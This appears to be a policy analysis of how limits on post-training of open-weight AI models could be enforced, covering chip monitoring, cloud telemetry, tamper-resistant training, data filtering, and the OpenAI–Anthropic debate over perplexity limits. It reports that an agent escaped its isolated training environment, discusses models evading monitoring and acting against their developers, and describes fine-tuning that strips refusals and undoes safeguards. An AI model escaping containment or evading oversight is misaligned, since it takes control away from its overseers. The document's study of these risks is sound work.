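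Checking which weights the chips are running would be more effective. A company that serves customers normally keeps a model's weights fixed between releases, but RL changes them at every step, including on chips that only generate answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring memory for changes to the weights, and estimates that this would take up to three years to develop. MIRI's system would support a list of approved models, and inspectors could also recompute a sample of answers with the approved weights and check whether they match. The match won't be perfect even for an honest operator, because two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, as Gholipour and colleagues point out. A single RL update might be too small to distinguish from these differences, but the combined effect of hundreds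 of updates probably would be large enough.

Distillation is the exception, because the teacher can be an approved model whose weights never change. A data center could use it to generate millions of training examples and pass every one of these checks. Inspectors would have to ask why anyone wanted the text and where it went. The records might contain some clues, since jobs that generate training data tend to arrive in large batches. But companies also run large batches to evaluate their models, so a batch would be little more than a reason to ask. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that checking only a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would tell inspectors too little about whether an operator is complying, and distillation is a good example of why.

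### Rented chips

A company that rents out chips normally knows less about a job than a fine-tuning service does, because the customer brings their own model, data and software. The company does know who pays and how many chip-hours they use.

Several researchers want governments to build on this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes Egan and Heim's proposal for "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, and later work in which computing companies would also keep records, verify what customers say and help enforce the rules. Ansari notes that such checks suit large training jobs, which come from a few identifiable customers and run for a long time. They are harder to apply to inference, which arrives as huge numbers of small requests, often from other software. Looking at individual requests also intrudes much more on people's privacy.

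Most of this is still only proposed. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP to the US government, but it lasted only until January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended. The EU's compute thresholds put duties on model developers, not on the companies whose chips they rent. Even if the executive order were still in force, it would do little about post-training, because its threshold was 1,000 times the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

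Providers could apply a stricter rule without reading customers' files. Nvidia chips constantly report their power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and other readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Its software classified work as training or something else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. It caught between 43% and 87% of training hidden by unfamiliar disguises of the hardest kind. The listed training runs include full fine-tuning and adapters but no RL.

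When few jobs are training, a false-alarm rate of 3% can make most flags wrong. If 1% of the jobs on a cloud were training, the software would correctly flag 0.99% of all jobs and wrongly flag about 3%, so about three flags in four would be mistakes. A provider could set the software to flag fewer jobs, but it would then miss more training. Even when a flag was correct, the customer would usually be training a model lawfully.

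A simpler method would be for the provider to start with the chip-hours it bills each customer for. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, $10^{22}$ FLOP takes an H100 about 2,800 hours, or roughly $5,600 to $8,400 in rent. A customer who uses fewer chip-hours than that is very unlikely to have reached the draft's monitoring threshold, whatever the workload. The provider could ask only larger customers to declare their work, then check their declarations against readings from the chips. This method would cover RL, because it counts chip-hours spent generating answers as well as those spent training on them. However, the provider would also have to question many businesses that only run models, which would annoy them.

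Rented chips are also easier to monitor reliably than a suspect's own data center, because the provider controls the underlying system and a customer can't easily falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that if the suspect owns the chips, the readings would need protection built into the hardware, which engineers still have to develop.

Customers could split a job among several providers, as they could with fine-tuning services, so a shared register would be useful here too. It would do some good even before every country joined. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China, which would lead the MIRI agreement, had 49 of these regions and the rest of the world had 52, so rules in those two countries would apply to about half of the regions.

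### Small private clusters

Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be hard below 100. These estimates make sense given how much electricity the chips use. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, while sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, similar to a home electric car charger.

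Governments could try to track the chips instead of searching for buildings. The draft asks them to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. This monitoring would miss some chips. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, or more than 300 clusters of 16.

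The required cluster size depends mainly on memory, because training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. The table shows how many 80 GB H100s it takes just to hold the weights.

| Open-weight model | Weights | Memory at one byte per weight | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 GB | 9 |
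| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 1,040 GB | 13 |

All of these fit on 16 H100s, with some room to spare for training. Lowering the limit to eight would leave 640 GB of memory, too little for the two largest. Owners could still fit them by storing each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. A tighter limit would therefore both slow down the 73-day run and make the strongest released models harder to retrain.

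RL also lets developers spread one run over many sites. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights trained with the help of volunteers' computers around the world. The volunteers' chips generated answers, while a central group of chips computed the updates and sent out new weights. A volunteer therefore needed only enough hardware to run the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* explains that RL suits this arrangement because the devices have to exchange weight updates less often.

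It isn't clear that training across many sites is a good way to produce the strongest models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released that November, on a single cluster of 512 H200s, which suggests that using many sites still has drawbacks. But other kinds of distributed training have grown too, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (March 2026) covered a distributed run for a model with 72 billion weights.

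The MIRI draft would treat all the sites in such a run as one cluster, so a large unmonitored run would be illegal even if every site were tiny. In theory, a hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in less than a day. But any of the hundred owners might reveal the project, and INTELLECT-2 recruited its volunteers publicly. The owner of a single cluster who is willing to wait ten weeks is probably harder for a treaty to deal with, because that person doesn't have to tell anyone.

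### Tracing a modified model to its base

Even if nobody noticed the training when it happened, inspectors may still discover it if someone makes the model public. If the weights are available, inspectors can usually identify the base model by comparing weights, because fine-tuning tends to leave a model's weights much closer to those of its base than to those of an unrelated model. If people can only send the model questions, inspectors have to rely on its answers.

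In 2025 Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena evaluated a test for whether one model was derived from another. It measures how often the two models choose the same next token and compares the result with the agreement between unrelated models. On a collection of more than 600 public models, with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of those it flagged really were derived. A regulator could use it to decide which developers to question, but one who relied on it alone would sometimes accuse the wrong developer. The share of false accusations would rise in a search through all of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, because nearly all of them would be unrelated to the base model in question.

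Odd details shared by two models can be more convincing evidence of copying than statistics. In 2024 a Chinese team noticed that Llama3-V, a model published by Stanford students, could read ancient characters on bamboo slips. The team had trained its own model to do this on data it had never released, and the two models made the same mistakes. The students apologized and withdrew Llama3-V.

When Cursor launched its commercial model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement didn't mention Kimi K2.5. A user found a model identifier that pointed to Kimi, and Cursor soon confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's model. Investigators can't count on finding such an identifier, and this one showed only which model Cursor had used, not how much training it had added, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a limit in FLOP. A regulator could at least require Cursor, as a known company,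 to hand over its records. If an anonymous user uploads a retrained model, investigators might identify its base model within hours but still not know whether the training took a day on one chip or ten weeks on sixteen.

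## Can models be built to resist later training?

A government that can't police retraining could act before a model is released, while the developer still holds every copy. It could require developers to build models that resist harmful retraining, or to test how dangerous a model becomes when retrained.

Developers can already make some kinds of dangerous knowledge harder to add to a published model. In the best-documented experiment, models initially trained on very little text about certain biological hazards resisted later training on 305 million tokens of it. But that later training cost only about $100 in chip time. Also, no published method seems to stop people from making an open-weight model more capable in general, which is what research limits are meant to prevent.

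### Leaving dangerous material out

Data filtering removes dangerous material before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on all the data and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stay in. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes only those about hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about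 8% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't drop.

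They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous biology documents for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted better than models with any other defense in all but one comparison. Earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack was still small. By the standard formula it took

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 3.05 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

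The run took 17 hours on two H200s. It used about as much compute as one of the ten-hour jobs in PostTrainBench, and roughly 1/800 of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than they did. The dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on which other models people can download. If one comparable open-weight model still has the knowledge, few attackers will bother to restore it in another.

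Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web could therefore find some of the information it lacks, although a person could also read the search results without the model's help.

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, but that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost any text.

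### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and tries to make it hard to bring out. In one family of methods, the training program repeatedly plays the attacker. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a few steps and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. In simplified form, the program minimizes

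$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) + \lambda\, H(\text{attack}(\theta)),$$

where $\theta$ is the original's weights, $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures damage to its ordinary abilities, $H$ measures the harmful ability that the simulated attack brings out, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

Another method, circuit breaking, trains adapters to scramble the numbers passed between a model's layers when the text is about a forbidden subject, and to leave them unchanged otherwise.

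These methods have done badly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but that independent testers have needed at most several hundred steps to undo even the best defenses. Defenses that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defenses probably fail partly because developers train against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one. The harmful knowledge is also still in the weights, so the attacker only has to uncover it.

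Users who mean no harm can undo these defenses by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the models quickly lost their protection. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own notes might remove the protection without noticing. The models trained on filtered data did not regain the missing knowledge, because the Wikipedia text didn't supply it.

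Circuit breaking can stop a model from using a dangerous passage that someone gives it, which is its one advantage over filtering. The two worked best together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Companies have been slow to adopt tamper-resistant safeguards. A late 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists none in the published weights of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

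### Removable modules

A vaccine laboratory may need knowledge of virology that a public model shouldn't have. A developer that filters this knowledge out of the training data would have to train two models to serve both uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to train one model whose dangerous knowledge sits in parts that the developer can delete.

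The model has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. The training data carry labels, which determine what the program updates:

- **General text** always updates the core. One time in five, the program also switches on a random module and updates it, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.
- **Virology text** passes through both the core and the virology module. The program always updates the module but updates the core only half the time, so most of the specialized knowledge ends up in the module.

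The developer could serve the complete model to approved laboratories and publish a copy without the virology module. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the underlying idea of controlling which data can change which weights.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for private code. Deleting a subject's module worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data from the start. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while the modular method needed one.

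Roland and colleagues score a model by how far through training an ordinary model is when it predicts the same text equally well. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, one topic scored 0.99 with its module in place. Another scored 0.61 without its module, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. A score of 0.61 means the model still predicts such text as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. Much of this remaining ability is probably general knowledge of language, and the gap grew as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

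The method did much better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against filtering's 0.85 (lower is better). Once a module has specialized in virology, unlabeled virology text seems to change mainly that module, whereas with filtering the same text changes the whole model. This tolerance for missing labels may matter more than the savings, because nobody labels trillions of tokens perfectly.

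There is much less evidence on retraining than on filtering. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens, 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether ordinary post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through, would weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

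Their models were dense, while the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts in such models. A developer that wants only one public version has less reason to use modules, since filtering the training data is simpler and works equally well if the labels are good.

### Testing the worst case

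A developer can also attack its own model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a technically skilled attacker who had good RL software and at least a million dollars for chips, but could not build such a model from scratch. At $2.50 per chip-hour and the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a million dollars buys about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 14 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

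Wallace and colleagues first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team then used OpenAI's own RL methods to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

Training the model on specialist biology tasks and on using a web browser substantially improved its performance in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

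Training the model on 264 problems from hacking competitions did little to improve its cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it never completed a realistic network attack without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and extra hacking practice didn't fix them.

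OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level in either field, and the company published the weights.

The study also casts doubt on weak forms of filtering. OpenAI had screened the pre-training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it. But either would satisfy a law that merely required developers to "filter".

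This kind of test is much more informative than testing only the version that a developer plans to release. It has two weaknesses as a basis for regulation. First, the result depends on the methods of the time. OpenAI's attackers had the best RL software of mid-2025, but the weights will still be available when much better methods are common. Second, the risk is judged against models that are already available. OpenAI partly justified the release by pointing out that other open-weight models were nearly as capable in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

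Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made a more modest attempt in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

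The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot still published a model that was far better at hacking than its July release.

The removal was probably also shallower than in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot could only have removed material from the post-training, and K3.1 Pro retains whatever K3 learned about hacking during pre-training.

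No one, including Moonshot, seems to have published a test of how much retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points. The existing evidence is mixed. Attacks on software suit RL because programs can check whether they succeeded, but Wallace and colleagues gained little from such training in 2025. An attacker may not need to retrain K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot reports that another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, solves 85.7% of the same tasks.

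The table compares what developers and researchers have tested.

| Model | Protection | Retraining in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' models, 6.9 billion weights | Filtered pre-training data | 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Roland and colleagues' models, up to 5 billion weights | Deleted modules | About 0.5 million tokens | Roughly as resistant as filtered models |
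| gpt-oss-120b | Some filtering, training to refuse | RL with OpenAI's own methods | Refusals gone; better at biology, little better at hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 3 trillion weights | No cyberattack material, probably only in later training | No published test | Unknown |

The careful experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than the one that most needs testing. Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of its cybersecurity risk. A delay gives software companies time to fix flaws, but it doesn't make the model harder to retrain afterwards.

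### Government tests in 2026

Governments have begun to test open-weight models before their weights are released, but they lack clear power to block a release. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes released a joint evaluation of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Because the weights were still private, the testers could not have retrained the model without Moonshot's help.

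The United States also has a voluntary review program for new models. Little about it is public, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models. (The news site Forkast mentions a White House framework under Executive Order 14409 with an August 1 deadline, which is probably the same program.) If MacCarthy is right, the review also excludes most modified models, because a company that retrains K3 and shares the result is releasing another open-weight model. There is no public sign that anyone has to resubmit a model after retraining it.

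MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which could misbehave in the same ways. He would make testing mandatory for both closed and open-weight models, as Anthropic also proposes, and ban models that fail. Such a ban could be enforced against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies even if it couldn't cover every copy.

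OpenAI's approach is to test a retrained version of an open-weight model as well as the original. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, which is true but doesn't help a tester who wants to know what a published model might become. A government could require tests of a retrained version before any release and let independent testers carry them out.

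Even that would miss some of what further post-training can add. Between July and October, Moonshot raised K3's score on its hacking test from 33.3% to 81%, or 90.5% without the removal, mostly through more post-training. K3's weights were public for most of that time, so another well-funded lab could have attempted the same improvement with no obligation to leave anything out. To anticipate K3.1 Pro, a tester in July would have had to do about as much post-training as Moonshot later did.

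### Specific knowledge and general ability

All these methods try to keep particular dangerous abilities out of a model without affecting its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues count it as a success that their filtered models did as well as ordinary ones in other subjects, and they want the protection to survive legitimate fine-tuning. A developer could download one of these models and use RL to make it better at mathematics, programming or planning, and if the protection worked as intended, nothing in the model would hinder this.

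A regulator might treat AI research as dangerous knowledge. Developers could filter machine learning papers out of the training data, or put that knowledge in a module and delete the module before release. This would resemble Scher's suggested cap on code in the training data, and it might make a released model less useful as an automated researcher. Nobody seems to have tested this approach, and it would probably work less well than it does for biology. O'Brien and colleagues rely on attackers being short of data, but papers and code on AI are free and plentiful. A filtered model could also read the papers when it needed them. Because programming skill is so closely tied to AI research, it may be impossible to remove one without damaging the other. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any overlapping abilities.

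Worst-case tests have so far left out this danger too. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a risk alongside biology and hacking, but Wallace and colleagues didn't test it. They judged that gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer. That was a reasonable guess in August 2025, but it looks doubtful after the RSI-Dojo experiment, in which fine-tuning made an open-weight model much better at training other models. A treaty that limits AI research would need a self-improvement test more than tests for biology or hacking.

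Stopping general improvement would require a model that nobody could usefully train at all, and no one seems to have a method for that when the weights are fully published. The defenses that Casper and colleagues survey concern harmful fine-tuning. Even if a model resisted every change to its own weights, developers could still distill it into another model. Many researchers are trying to make models easier to improve. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a modular model in which a developer can add or upgrade one subject without retraining the rest.

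The closest thing to a general defense is to withhold part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this as steps before a full release:

- **Split deployment.** The developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own servers, so users can't retrain the whole model. They may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though, or distill them.
- **Hardware locking.** The model runs only on approved, secure chips, which many users don't have.
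- **Encryption.** The developer publishes an encrypted model and remains the only one who can prepare inputs for it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Each of these would leave the developer, or whoever approves the chips, able to refuse. Casper and colleagues don't consider any of them an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently.

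## Would incomplete limits still slow AI progress?

Incomplete limits would probably delay the strongest AI models by months or a few years, but they would do much less to keep someone from teaching a released model one new skill. People who disagree about whether such limits work often have different aims in mind. A rule that a thousand hobbyists ignore has failed if the aim is to prevent misuse, but it may be good enough for delaying superintelligence, as long as the hobbyists can't come close to building it.

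### Permanent weights and small runs

Nobody can take back published weights, and a small training run is enough for many purposes. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, undermined the model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues spent about $100 on chip time to teach a model some biology it lacked. These are good reasons to doubt that a limit on training could prevent misuse.

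Incomplete limits on post-training might still slow progress at the frontier. Released weights can't be recalled, so everyone will still be able to do at least what today's released models can do. But a copy of Kimi K3 on someone's disk doesn't improve by itself. Going further takes better methods, more compute or better base models, and a law can affect all of these.

### Chips, companies and secrets

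*The Open Weight Paradox* puts the United States' share of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters at roughly three-quarters, and China's at about 15%. Rules that worked in those two countries would cover about 90% of that performance. Other countries could still have many 16-chip clusters, but few sites where anyone could train a leading model.

Post-training at the frontier may also need more chips than it used to. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how labs made little progress for a time in scaling up pre-training. They instead applied large amounts of RL to models they already had, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. RL takes a lot of compute because each graded answer supplies so little information. If further gains keep requiring this much compute, the developers who make them will need clusters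 that inspectors can find.

Lawful companies also do most frontier AI work. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Cursor all have staff, investors and customers, so they would very likely obey a clear ban. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That range is speculative, but it is hard to dispute that penalties would reduce research. It is less clear how much the remaining researchers could achieve once AI agents do most of the research for them.

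A research limit would also slow the spread of new methods. DeepSeek published its RL algorithm in 2024, and anyone could use it within days. TrainExplorer's agents choose from a library of more than 300 papers. If companies stopped publishing, people with small clusters would have to rediscover each new method or wait for a leak. The limit would only slow the spread of future methods, because published papers, like released weights, can't be withdrawn.

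### OpenAI's proposal to limit text prediction

If nobody could train better base models, post-training might eventually run out of things to improve. A late-2026 debate between OpenAI and Anthropic provides some evidence on this, because it concerned a rule that would limit pre-training but not post-training.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

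$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's "loss", the quantity that pre-training tries to reduce.

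Pachocki's reason for choosing this measure is that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, and that most other training methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to do so. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. (These must be logarithms, because perplexity itself can't be less than 1.)

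Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

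### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The table compares models by loss, which doesn't reflect anything a model learns from RL, and by their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures come from Kaplan's post, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

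| Models | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so their numbers aren't comparable, but each row of the table compares models from the same company.

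Companies could also game the perplexity measure. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every word that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with such a word, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens, would be harder to judge.

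Kaplan's last objection matters most for post-training. If a rule limits only pre-training, companies will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. A partial rule could therefore make AI development slower but more dangerous.

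Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would detect gains from post-training. But they only work on models that a company is willing to have tested, and testing a finished model comes too late to prevent its training. Neither company's proposal would affect someone who retrains a downloaded model.

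### How much would post-training make up for?

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit like OpenAI's. Vladimir Ivanov's team measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its release date and its base model's perplexity. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number.

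Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this ratio held under a perplexity limit, progress would be roughly half as fast. After two years, models would be about a year behind where they would otherwise have been, with a range of 6 to 16 months based on the confidence interval.

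The real effect could be larger, because some of the gains at fixed perplexity probably came from distilling stronger models, which would also improve more slowly under a limit. But companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more money and staff into post-training, as Kaplan warns, which could make the effect smaller. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

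OpenAI's history suggests that post-training can sometimes make up for almost all the progress that a limit on base models would block. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's score, it could still have built GPT-5.2. But reasoning models may have been a one-time jump, and OpenAI's base models have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. METR, which tests AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen four to ten times as fast in 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A limit adopted now would therefore block more progress than a limit adopted in 2023 would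 have.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the AI Futures Project, which also wants slower progress, finds it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). That researcher could then probably build even smarter models despite a limit on new base models. The analysis is about the leading companies, whose best base models aren't public. If the same is true of released models, such a limit would come too late, and only limits on post-training and research would help.

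Even so, Larsen and colleagues support OpenAI's proposal. They argue that a rule can be incomplete without doing harm. It would do harm if it crowded out a better rule, but they think a real standard would more likely be a starting point for stricter ones. Their argument is reasonable for a voluntary standard that a few companies could amend in a month. A treaty is much harder to change, so its gaps would matter more.

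### A limit that weakens every year

A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed to reach the same overall ability. Epoch AI explains that this later method compares models' abilities with the compute used to train them, then estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

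If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP after $t$ years can do what takes

$$10^{23} \times r^{t}$$

today. After two years at the threefold rate, that is $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost the MIRI draft agreement's limit for new models. At the sixfold rate it is $3.6 \times 10^{24}$, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. The owner of 16 H100s, who needs 73 days for $10^{23}$ FLOP, could then do in those 73 days what would take the same chips about seven years with today's methods.

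Neither group measured post-training alone. Ho's first estimate concerns text prediction, the goal of pre-training, and the second combines pre-training and post-training. Post-training methods could be improving faster or more slowly than either estimated rate.

A working research limit would also slow the rate at which methods improve. The table shows the effective compute of $10^{23}$ FLOP after two years if methods improved at full speed, half speed or a tenth of full speed.

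| Speed of progress in methods | Starting from threefold a year (FLOP) | Starting from sixfold a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
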